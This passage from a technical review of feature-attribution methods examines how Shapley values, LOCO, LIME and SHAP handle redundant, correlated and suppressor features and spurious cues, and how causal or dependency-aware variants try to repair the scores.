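$X_2$ receives credit in the three orders where it appears before $X_3$, and $X_1$ in the two where it appears before both of the others. Together the two redundant features receive 39% of the total. A feature is redundant if it adds nothing when it comes last, but the Shapley value averages over every position, so a redundant feature can still score well because of what it adds in earlier positions.

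The ranking in this example is sensible because $X_3$ comes first, but no threshold score separates the redundant features from the rest. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that this undermines the use of Shapley values for selecting features.

MinShap instead takes the minimum of each row in the same table, giving 0, 0 and 1. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) takes the maximum, giving 1, 2 and 3, and proves that duplicating features leaves its scores unchanged. Neither set of scores adds up to the 3 units available, so neither method satisfies the efficiency axiom.

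### Leaving one feature out

An older way to measure importance is to remove a feature, refit the model and see how much worse it predicts. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define it as

$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X))^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - \mu(X))^2\bigr],$$

where $\mu$ is the best prediction of $Y$ from all the features and $\mu_{-j}$ the best prediction without feature $j$. In the chain, LOCO is what each feature adds when it comes last: 0 for $X_1$, 0 for $X_2$ and 1 for $X_3$.

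When features are dropped one at a time, exact copies always get zero importance. In the lending data, with $Y$ as the bank's decision, dropping income raises the expected squared error from 0 to 1/8. Dropping either $B$ or $C$ alone leaves the error at 0 because the other remains. Dropping both raises it to 1/8, so credit history matters exactly as much as income. An analyst would discover this only by removing the two columns together.

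The effect is weaker when the overlap is partial. In a linear model, a feature's LOCO value is its squared coefficient times the error left when we predict that feature from the others. For two normal features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, this error is 0.19, so each feature keeps about a fifth of the value it would have if the two were independent. In a *TempShap* (2026) example with two equally noisy copies of one signal, leave-one-out scores credited the pair with about half of its joint value, because either copy could partly replace the other. When the correlation was only 0.20, leave-one-out and the paper's Shapley-based scores were indistinguishable.

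Shapley values give two collinear features equal positive scores where LOCO gives both zero, and some statisticians have argued that this solves the problem. Verdinelli and Wasserman disagree. If $d$ features are identical and only the first has a nonzero coefficient $\beta$, each feature's Shapley value is $\beta^2/d$, which also approaches zero as $d$ grows. If the coefficients belong to the other features instead, the first still receives an equal share. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values take far more computation than LOCO and offer little beyond it.

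That verdict seems too harsh when there are only a few copies. With a score of 1/6 for each credit column, the applicant can at least see that credit history played a part. LOCO's zeros correctly show that the bank could delete any one of these columns without losing accuracy, but they are misleading when someone reads them as reasons for a decision.

### Equivalent models with different scores

The marginal value function avoids the effect that Kumar and colleagues derived. If the model computes $A \cdot B$, the unused column $C$ scores zero, and $A$ and $B$ keep their scores of 3/8 each. But marginal scores differ between formulas that give the same decision for every possible applicant, as the table shows for four such formulas.

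| Formula | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A \cdot B$ | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| $A \cdot C$ | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| $A \cdot (B + C)/2$ | 3/8 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| $A \cdot B \cdot C$ | 1/3 | 5/24 | 5/24 |

The conditional scores are 5/12, 1/6 and 1/6 for all four. LIME samples each column separately, so it also gives more credit to whichever copy the formula uses. These differences accurately describe the formulas, but the training data give no reason to prefer one formula over another, so which one the model learns depends on accidents of training.

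*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how gradient boosting, a popular type of model, chooses between two highly correlated features. Gradient boosting builds decision trees in sequence and fits each tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tiny numerical difference can decide which of the two features the first tree uses. The remaining errors then slightly favour the same feature, and its advantage grows over later trees.

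One experiment used groups of five features with correlations of 0.9 and equal true importance. The top feature's share of SHAP importance in a group grew as trees were added to a single model, but stayed flat when the same number of trees was divided among independently trained models and the scores were averaged. Adding trees to a single model can therefore make its explanations less reproducible.

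In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are redundant, no method can guarantee a ranking of a single model's features that is faithful (it follows the model), stable (it stays the same after retraining) and complete (it ranks every pair). Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on $B$, and another produces an equally good model that relies more on $C$. A faithful and complete ranking has to put $B$ above $C$ for the first model and $C$ above $B$ for the second, so it cannot be stable. For features with symmetrical roles, the order can flip in half of all retrainings.

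Their theorem concerns global rankings, such as those by average absolute SHAP score, and applies whenever such a pair of models exists. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found the instability in 68%. They also derived how unevenly boosting divides credit between two equivalent features. Under simplifying assumptions about how trees choose their splits, the favoured feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much credit as the other, or about five times as much when their correlation $\rho$ is 0.9.

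### Correlated inputs in a geoscience benchmark

The instability matters most to people who use a model to learn about the world. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues studied it with synthetic maps of sea surface temperature in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (2025). Each map had 460 ocean cells, and neighbouring cells had similar temperatures, as in real data. The target was a sum of nonlinear functions, one per cell, so the researchers knew exactly how much each cell contributed.

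They created nine versions of the data with increasingly strong correlations and used four training-set sizes, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 maps. For each combination they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 360 in all. They then compared the networks' SHAP maps with the true contributions. KernelSHAP needed 10,000 model evaluations per map, because its scores still changed from run to run at 5,000.

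Krell and colleagues expected stronger correlation to lower the average agreement between explanations and the truth. With 1,000 training maps, the average did not fall and at first rose, but agreement varied much more, with some explanations matching the truth very well and others very badly. With a million training maps, agreement was high at every level of correlation.

A poor match could mean that SHAP misdescribed the network, or that the network learned a different function from the true one. Krell and colleagues favour the second explanation for two reasons. First, the scores predicted the effect of altering parts of the input about equally well at all levels of correlation. Second, scoring a block of cells as a single feature gave almost the same result as adding up the scores of its cells.

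The comparison of blocks with cells is weaker evidence than it looks. If a function is a sum of one term per cell, a block's marginal score always equals the sum of its cells' scores, however strong the correlations. A network that had learned such a function would pass this check automatically. The lending model would be a harder test because one feature's effect depends on another.

Using two-by-two blocks instead of single cells still brought the SHAP maps much closer to the truth, because the networks mostly differed in which of several neighbouring cells they used. Explanations that agreed across networks also tended to agree with the truth, which gives researchers a rough check when they don't know the true contributions. Krell and colleagues also tried LIME but dropped it because its scores had practically no agreement with the truth.

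### Detecting redundancy from the scores

Split credit can also be a clue that a dataset contains redundant features. In an earlier study by Kaur and colleagues, 3 of 11 data scientists who explored a model with SHAP or a similar tool mentioned redundant features. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tested whether the scores contain enough information to detect such features. They gave the task to a neural network, which they call an agent.

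The researchers used the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, in which the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. They drew many samples from it and trained a new model on each. In about half of the samples, two features carried the same information. In the others, they randomised one of the two so that only the other was informative. For each sample, the agent received the data, model predictions and explanations for 1,000 people, and had to decide whether the redundancy was present. The researchers also varied the percentage of people for whom the two features matched.

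| Agent receives | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 74.7% | 78.3% | 87.5% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| LIME scores | 56.7% | 57.3% | 54.5% | 54.8% | 55.3% |
| No explanation | 57.6% | 56.6% | 53.7% | 55.2% | 58.8% |

With SHAP scores, the agent's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 99.7% as the redundancy grew. With LIME scores, it stayed near 55%, which is little better than guessing and no better than with no explanation. This result favours SHAP because redundancy leaves a consistent pattern in its scores that a learner can find.

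The agent without explanations still saw the data, where a direct comparison of the two columns would have revealed the match, so the low figures do not prove that the information was missing. An analyst who suspects a particular pair of columns can make that comparison without SHAP.

The agent also had advantages that most people lack, because it learned from up to 1,000 labelled examples, each containing 1,000 explanations. Chen and colleagues tested people on another data fault, in which the average age replaced some of the real ages in the data, but not on redundant features. The agent detected that fault every time from 1,000 SHAP explanations, while people who saw plots of the same scores were right 67.4% of the time. With LIME, people were right 48.0% of the time.

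## What the scores reveal about spurious correlations

LIME correctly showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". This example doesn't show whether people who see such scores will notice that a model relies on a spurious correlation, or whether a model that doesn't would get similar scores.

### The husky and wolf study

The best-known evidence comes from the paper that introduced LIME, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

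The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, which were wrong only for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions.

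| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no control group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow anyway, as 12 already had. The study also didn't include a trustworthy classifier, so explanations that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same fall in trust.

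In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues compared the original newsgroup classifier with a version retrained after they removed many of the misleading words by hand. The cleaned version was less accurate on held-out posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on the new web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). Crowd workers who saw explanations of both versions side by side were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages. Other workers marked words for deletion from the original classifier, and after three rounds of under four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. These were favourable conditions, because "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion.

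A later husky and wolf experiment, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), included control groups. It measured how well people could predict a biased classifier's answers after studying examples. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), one group saw explanations, one saw none, and one saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the model. People who saw explanations from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or Occlusion, which covers part of an image and records how the output changes, did significantly better than those who saw none. People who saw the unrelated maps did worse than those who saw no explanations. None of the methods helped people understand a model's failures on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, where no single planted cue explained the model's answers.

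### When users do not know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help an engineer who doesn't suspect a problem. They used hand X-rays in five bone-age categories, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a network could learn to recognise the class by that signal.

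They then checked that the networks had done so. They took images that lacked the signal and that a network assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many the network then assigned to the linked class. If more than 85% switched, they called the model spurious. A normal model had to stay below 10% for every signal and every class.

They tested three types of explanation:

- Four attribution methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each pixel changes: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.
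- TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images.
- Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

The test did not include LIME or SHAP, but it included Integrated Gradients, whose scores, like SHAP's, add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. For the attribution methods, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the scores using an index of visual similarity. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

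| Maps compared | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on images with the signal, and the signal's true location | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Spurious and normal models on images with the signal | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
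| Spurious and normal models on images without the signal | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The maps located the tag reasonably well when it was in the image, but they missed the blur even though the model relied on it. They also produced false positives. On tagged images, the normal model's maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the tag's location, although adding the tag rarely changed that model's answer.

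Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last comparison that the maps don't reveal a model's reliance on the spurious signal when that signal is absent from the image. By their own scale, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for the two models, so the maps did differ. But an engineer usually has only one model, without an unaffected one to compare it with, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

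TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it did not detect the blur. Its scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as parts of the hand, did not show that a model was relying on something else.

The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

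| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. The explanations may still have raised some doubts, since without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model a point below the normal one, while people who saw no explanation rated both models the same. But a rating of 3 is neutral and wouldn't stop a hospital from deploying the model.

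### New evidence on false alarms

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a highlighted watermark means that a model has learned to rely on it. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats did, so the watermark carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

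The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their performance, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer indicated the class. Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. The average importance of the watermark's location was about twice the average for the whole image when a test image had the watermark, and about equal to it when the image did not, whichever version the network had trained on.

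For Gradient SHAP, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 63% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had indicated the class during training explained only 2%. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the model, produced similar maps. When the researchers reversed the numerical code for brightness, which does not change the picture, Gradient SHAP gave the watermark's area less importance with the watermark present than with it absent.

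Some of the credit that looks false may be correct. The networks that had never seen a watermark dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 on test images where most dogs had one, so the watermark affected their answers. That explanation doesn't work as well for the networks trained on the evenly spread watermark. They scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image, yet their maps highlighted the watermark almost as much as those of the networks that relied on it. These results concern visually striking marks in photographs and may not apply to columns in a table.

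*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Researchers added coughs to recordings of emotional speech and trained a classifier that came to rely on them. Their explanations located the coughs well, scoring 0.92 on the same kind of scale. But a classifier trained on the original recordings also gave some importance to an added cough, probably because it had rarely encountered one. A developer who saw only that classifier's explanation could have wrongly suspected that it had learned a shortcut.

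Held-out accuracy often doesn't help either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that validation and test data usually contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, therefore tests the model's behaviour directly. Suppose reviews that contain a certain word are usually positive. The method collects the negative training reviews that contain the word and counts how often the classifier wrongly calls them positive. If this error is significantly more common than in reviews without the word, the method tests the word further with edited texts. This can distinguish a model that relies on a cue from one that merely gives it a high score, if the list of candidate cues includes the right one.

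### Suppressor variables

A feature can also get a high score when it has no association, spurious or otherwise, with the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also depends on age, so a good model adjusts each reading for the patient's age. Age is a suppressor variable here, which means it improves the prediction only by cancelling noise in another feature.

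Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce this to two features. The outcome $z$ is 1 or −1, and independent noise $\eta$ distorts the measurement of it:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = z.$$

The model is always right. To make the scores easy to work out, let $\eta$ also be 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the medical example, $z$ is 1 for people with the disease, $\eta$ is 1 for older people, and $x_1$ is blood pressure relative to the average. Someone who knew only $x_2$ would do no better than guessing, but would be right 75% of the time knowing only $x_1$. The average output is 0, so the two Shapley values add up to the prediction.

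| Patient | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction | Marginal scores of $x_1$, $x_2$ | Conditional scores of $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, older | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Ill, younger | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Healthy, older | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, −1 | −1/2, −1/2 |
| Healthy, younger | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |

For the younger patient with the disease, marginal SHAP attributes the whole prediction to age, which is unrelated to the disease. The patient's blood pressure is average, and the model predicts illness because an average reading is high for a young person. The conditional rule splits the credit equally here, so it still credits age. LIME also credits age. Wilming and colleagues show that when LIME draws its samples from a normal distribution, its coefficients are roughly proportional to the model's weights, which are 1 and −1.

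Looking only at the highest scores would not remove suppressors. In a more general version of the example, the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear model then gives the suppressor a weight of $-cs_1/s_2$ times that of the informative feature, so the suppressor's weight can be more than twice as large in magnitude.

Haufe and colleagues consider it an error to give a suppressor credit. They propose that a feature should receive a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, because people who use explanations to check a model or learn about a disease usually assume such an association. A doctor who sees a high score for age might conclude that the disease depends on age, or reject a good model because it appears to be based on that dependence.

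The credit given to $x_2$ is correct as a description of the model. Changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed changes the output, so a score of zero would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the model uses its inputs. Removing $x_2$ would also make the model worse, whereas removing a spurious feature can make a model more reliable on new data. Both kinds of feature can get high scores, and the scores do not distinguish between them.

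The proposed rule also has a drawback. In the earlier example of two coins and whether they match, both coins would have to score zero, because neither is associated with the outcome on its own. For this reason, Martin and Haufe (2026) accept in *cc-Shapley* that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. They try to keep the credit features earn in combination while removing the misleading credit.

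Their example is a blood glucose test for diabetes in which the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. The reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes, and $U$ is noise. After 10 grams of carbohydrate, we would expect a reading of 89 without diabetes and 129 with it. After 110 grams, we would expect 129 without diabetes. The same reading of 129 is therefore alarming after a light breakfast and normal after a heavy one. Ordinary Shapley values accordingly give high carbohydrate intake a negative score, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes.

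Martin and Haufe replace the observed values of the other features with values set by intervention, in Pearl's sense. Setting the glucose reading by hand breaks its link to breakfast and diabetes, so knowing about breakfast no longer helps predict diabetes, and breakfast's score is zero. Computing these scores requires a causal diagram of which variables influence which, and the data alone do not generally supply one.

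### What an impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some scores cannot be used to reliably determine even simple facts about the model, such as whether its output changes when one feature moves slightly. The theorem covers every attribution method that meets two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output, and if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score must depend only on its own function.

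Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP generally lacks the second when features are dependent. In Rozenfeld's linear model, for example, one feature's conditional score depended on the other feature's coefficient. LIME's scores don't have to add up, so the theorem doesn't cover LIME either.

The result assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline data lie outside the small range. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

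A case with one feature shows why the result holds. The score must then equal $f(x)$ minus the average output. Let $x = 0$, with baseline data spread evenly between −1 and 1. The functions $f(x) = 0$, $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = -x$ all score 0, though one is flat, one rises and one falls. Now take a function that is 0 within 0.2 of the origin and then rises with slope $k$ away from the origin in both directions. Its average is $0.32k$, so its score is $-0.32k$. Depending on $k$, that score can be any number, even though the output is constant near $x$.

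Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same is true with many features. For any behaviour near $x$ and any score, some model in the set has both. If someone uses the score to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as "the output changes" and "the output stays the same", their guaranteed chances of being right in the two cases add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin gives a total of 1 as well.

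This guarantee concerns the worst case, and real networks might behave better, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well each method could predict whether the output varied unusually strongly as a feature moved by up to 10% of its range, and whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all tests. LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

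Bilodeau and colleagues use the term "spurious feature identification" for the narrower question of whether the output changes. Their test can show whether a model responds to small changes in a watermark's pixels, but not whether the watermark is a misleading cue. SHAP compares a prediction with the whole population, so its scores unsurprisingly reveal little about small changes. This limitation still matters because people read a score near zero as proof that a model ignores a feature.

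*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because it concerns complex models, and gives a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. This objection seems overstated, since the single-feature example needs only straight lines.

The theorem limits what people can learn from the scores, but they can still query the model. To find out whether the output changes when a feature moves, they can move it and look. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach when there is a known limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. With $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a change of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability

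$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give a detection rate of about 92% for one feature. For ten features that can change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 trials, because the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. That is only twice the 10,000 evaluations that Krell and colleagues needed for one KernelSHAP map, but a watermark with hundreds of pixels would require too many trials without a more selective search. The limit $L$ is also rarely known for a real network.

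### Two features that always agree

Unlimited queries would show exactly how a model responds to its inputs, but not what causes the outcome. Suppose two genes are either both active or both inactive in every patient, and only one of them causes a disease. The data on gene activity and illness can be the same whichever gene is the cause.

Identical data lead to the same trained model, given the same training procedure and random seed. Any score calculated only from the data and the model must then be the same in both cases, even though the right answer is different. This includes scores from LIME, both versions of SHAP and any future method that uses only the data and the model.

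Queries with only one gene active would show which gene the model's formula uses. But that depends on accidents of training, as with the duplicate credit columns, so it isn't evidence about the disease. The screening test in *UNMASK* would not help either, because it requires examples in which a cue is present but the usual label is wrong. Such patients would have both genes active, so they could not separate the two.

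Martin and Haufe can get different scores for the two genes only by supplying a causal diagram, and the answer then comes from that diagram. Without a diagram, biologists would need to find patients with only one of the genes active, or switch off one gene in an experiment and see whether the disease still develops.

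## Repairs that keep a score for every feature

Several methods give a score to each feature or group of features while trying to prevent credit from being split between overlapping features or shifted from one to another. Most of them need information that LIME and SHAP don't, such as which columns overlap or which feature influences which.

### Dropping correlated features before training

The simplest repair is to delete overlapping columns and retrain the model. If the bank deletes $C$, the model can only compute $A \cdot B$, and income and credit history score 3/8 each under both the marginal and the conditional rule. But these scores describe the new model, so they don't help an applicant the old model has already rejected.

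In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) took two sets of network traffic records and removed every feature that had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature. This removed 15 of 91 features from the first dataset and 30 of 77 from the second. After they retrained the models, the top features by SHAP were different, except for a neural network on the first dataset, where none of the top features had been closely correlated with another. They conclude that correlation is another source of inconsistent explanations.

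Part of that change was automatic, because a deleted feature such as minimum packet length can no longer appear in a ranking. On the second dataset, the top features also changed when the researchers changed only the random seed. Taken literally, their rule deletes both members of a correlated pair. In the lending data, it would remove $B$ and $C$ and leave only income.

A more careful rule clusters correlated features and keeps one from each cluster. *I Choose You* (Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with five other ways of selecting ten features, and measured how far LIME and SHAP then agreed on the top five. Clustering gave the best agreement on synthetic data with exact copies of features added. When the added features were pure noise, clustering lowered both agreement and accuracy, since a noise feature correlates with nothing and so gets its own cluster. On three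 real intrusion datasets the gains were mostly small, and some selections reduced agreement. Agreement is also a doubtful target, because in one synthetic test choosing features at random gave the best agreement on the order of the top features, while accuracy fell sharply.

Dropping a feature that isn't an exact copy of another can also make a model less accurate. Dietz and colleagues built a target as the sum of two highly correlated inputs, one of which grew exponentially. A linear regression had no error with both inputs, but a mean squared error of 0.53 with only the first and 69.8 with only the second.

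Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, had the same problem with loan data. They ranked features by SHAP and removed the lower-ranked member of each highly correlated pair, but they kept all of the top ten because removing one often made the model worse. Overlapping features near the top therefore stayed in the model, where their overlap is most likely to distort the scores. The removals barely changed accuracy. For one model, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model picks out defaulters, rose from 0.3487 to 0.3493.

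### Scoring groups of features

An analyst can also keep every column and treat $B$ and $C$ as one player in the Shapley formula, so that both are known or both are unknown. The lending model then has two players, and each scores

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \tfrac12\bigr) = \tfrac38.$$

This makes the scores of income and credit history equal again, whereas adding up the separate conditional scores of $B$ and $C$ gave only 1/3. The scores are also the same for $A \cdot B$, $A \cdot C$ and the other equivalent formulas, because the procedure never runs the model on a row where the two copies differ. More generally, the marginal and conditional rules give the same group scores when the groups are independent. Grouping also saves time, since twenty features in five groups have only 32 subsets of groups to evaluate.

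Choosing the groups is the hard part, because real features rarely fall into independent blocks. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, which have a correlation of only 0.4 with each other. A cut-off of 0.7 puts all three in one group, because the first feature links the other two. Those two then share a single score, even though they may affect the outcome separately. Splitting the three into smaller groups would leave strongly correlated features in different groups.

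The choice also affects the scores of features outside the group, even when all the features are independent. If a bank approves a loan only when three independent conditions hold, each true half the time, then each condition gets a score of 7/24 for an approved applicant. If the analyst merges the second and third conditions, the first condition's score rises to 5/16, although the model and data are unchanged.

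A group score also doesn't separate the features inside the group, so an auditor can't tell from it whether the model uses a sensitive attribute or a harmless column that matches it.

### Using a known causal order

Another repair uses knowledge of which features influence which. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues keep the Shapley average but define the value function as

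$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr],$$

where setting a feature also changes whatever it influences in the world. Janzing and colleagues applied the same notation only to the numbers fed to the model, which led them to the marginal rule. For Heskes and colleagues, setting the season to winter lowers the expected temperature.

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed in 2019, use causal knowledge to choose which feature orders to average over, keeping only those in which causes come before their effects. They fill in missing values with the conditional rule, but one can also combine the restricted orders with the causal value function.

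Heskes and colleagues compare these options on a model that ignores its first feature, $f(x_1, x_2) = \beta x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. The table shows the score of $x_1$ as a multiple of $\alpha\beta x_1$.

| How the features are related | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
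| $x_1$ influences $x_2$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $x_2$ influences $x_1$ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A third factor influences both | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each influences the other | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The marginal and conditional columns are constant because those rules do not use the causal structure. Causal scores give $x_1$ credit only when changing it would change $x_2$.

A model of bicycle rentals in Washington shows the practical difference. On both 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees and the model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals. Marginal scores were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions to temperature. Asymmetric scores put most of the weight on the season. Causal scores gave weight to both temperature and season, reflecting that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Heskes and colleagues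 did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether people find such explanations more useful.

The method requires only a partial causal order of the features, not a complete causal diagram. For features at the same level, the analyst also states whether their dependence comes from a common cause or from mutual influence. The software must then estimate conditional distributions, which raises the same difficulties as in conditional SHAP.

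A mistake in the causal order can greatly change asymmetric scores. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature scores 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no influence on the second. The causal scores stay at 1/4 for both features.

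Causal knowledge helps less with the duplicate column. If $B$ and $C$ are both copies of one record, editing one column doesn't change the other, so the causal scores equal the marginal ones and still depend on which copy the formula uses. If the bank's software copies $B$ into $C$, the asymmetric conditional scores of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 5/12, 1/3 and 0. $B$ no longer shares its credit with $C$, but credit history still scores less than income, because $A$ comes after $B$ in two of the three permitted orders.

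### Using known dependencies between columns

Database designers often know that one column determines another, which they call a functional dependency. An applicant's age, for example, determines whether the bank records their life stage as "young", "middle" or "older". *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses such rules to exclude impossible inputs. When a subset contains the age 35, it also sets the life stage to "middle". For columns that no rule covers, it fills in values as KernelSHAP does.

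The rules come from the design of the database, the query that produced the training table, and a search of the table for columns that always determine others. In one loan example, KernelSHAP ranked life stage as the most important reason for a rejection, with a score of 0.23. RelShap gave life stage a score of zero and ranked age first.

Lee and colleagues also tested a function that depended only on age for every possible applicant, but added an error whenever age and life stage contradicted each other. KernelSHAP produced contradictory inputs for 31.8% of the subsets it evaluated, and an estimator of conditional SHAP did so for 4.8%. RelShap produced none and always gave age the larger score, while the other methods sometimes ranked life stage first. Because the function added errors only on impossible inputs, the test was bound to favour a method that excludes them. Lee and colleagues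 acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether people find the resulting scores more useful. They also warn that a small table may suggest dependencies that don't hold in general, which would distort the scores.

RelShap can also save computation. If $a$ determines $b$, then knowing $a$ is the same as knowing both, so the program can compute one result and reuse it for the other case.

The same equivalence means exact copies still share credit. $B$ and $C$ determine each other, so the scores are 5/12, 1/6 and 1/6, as under the conditional rule. Functional dependencies also don't cover ordinary correlations, such as that between income and postcode, where one value makes another likely without determining it.

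### Reweighting the training data

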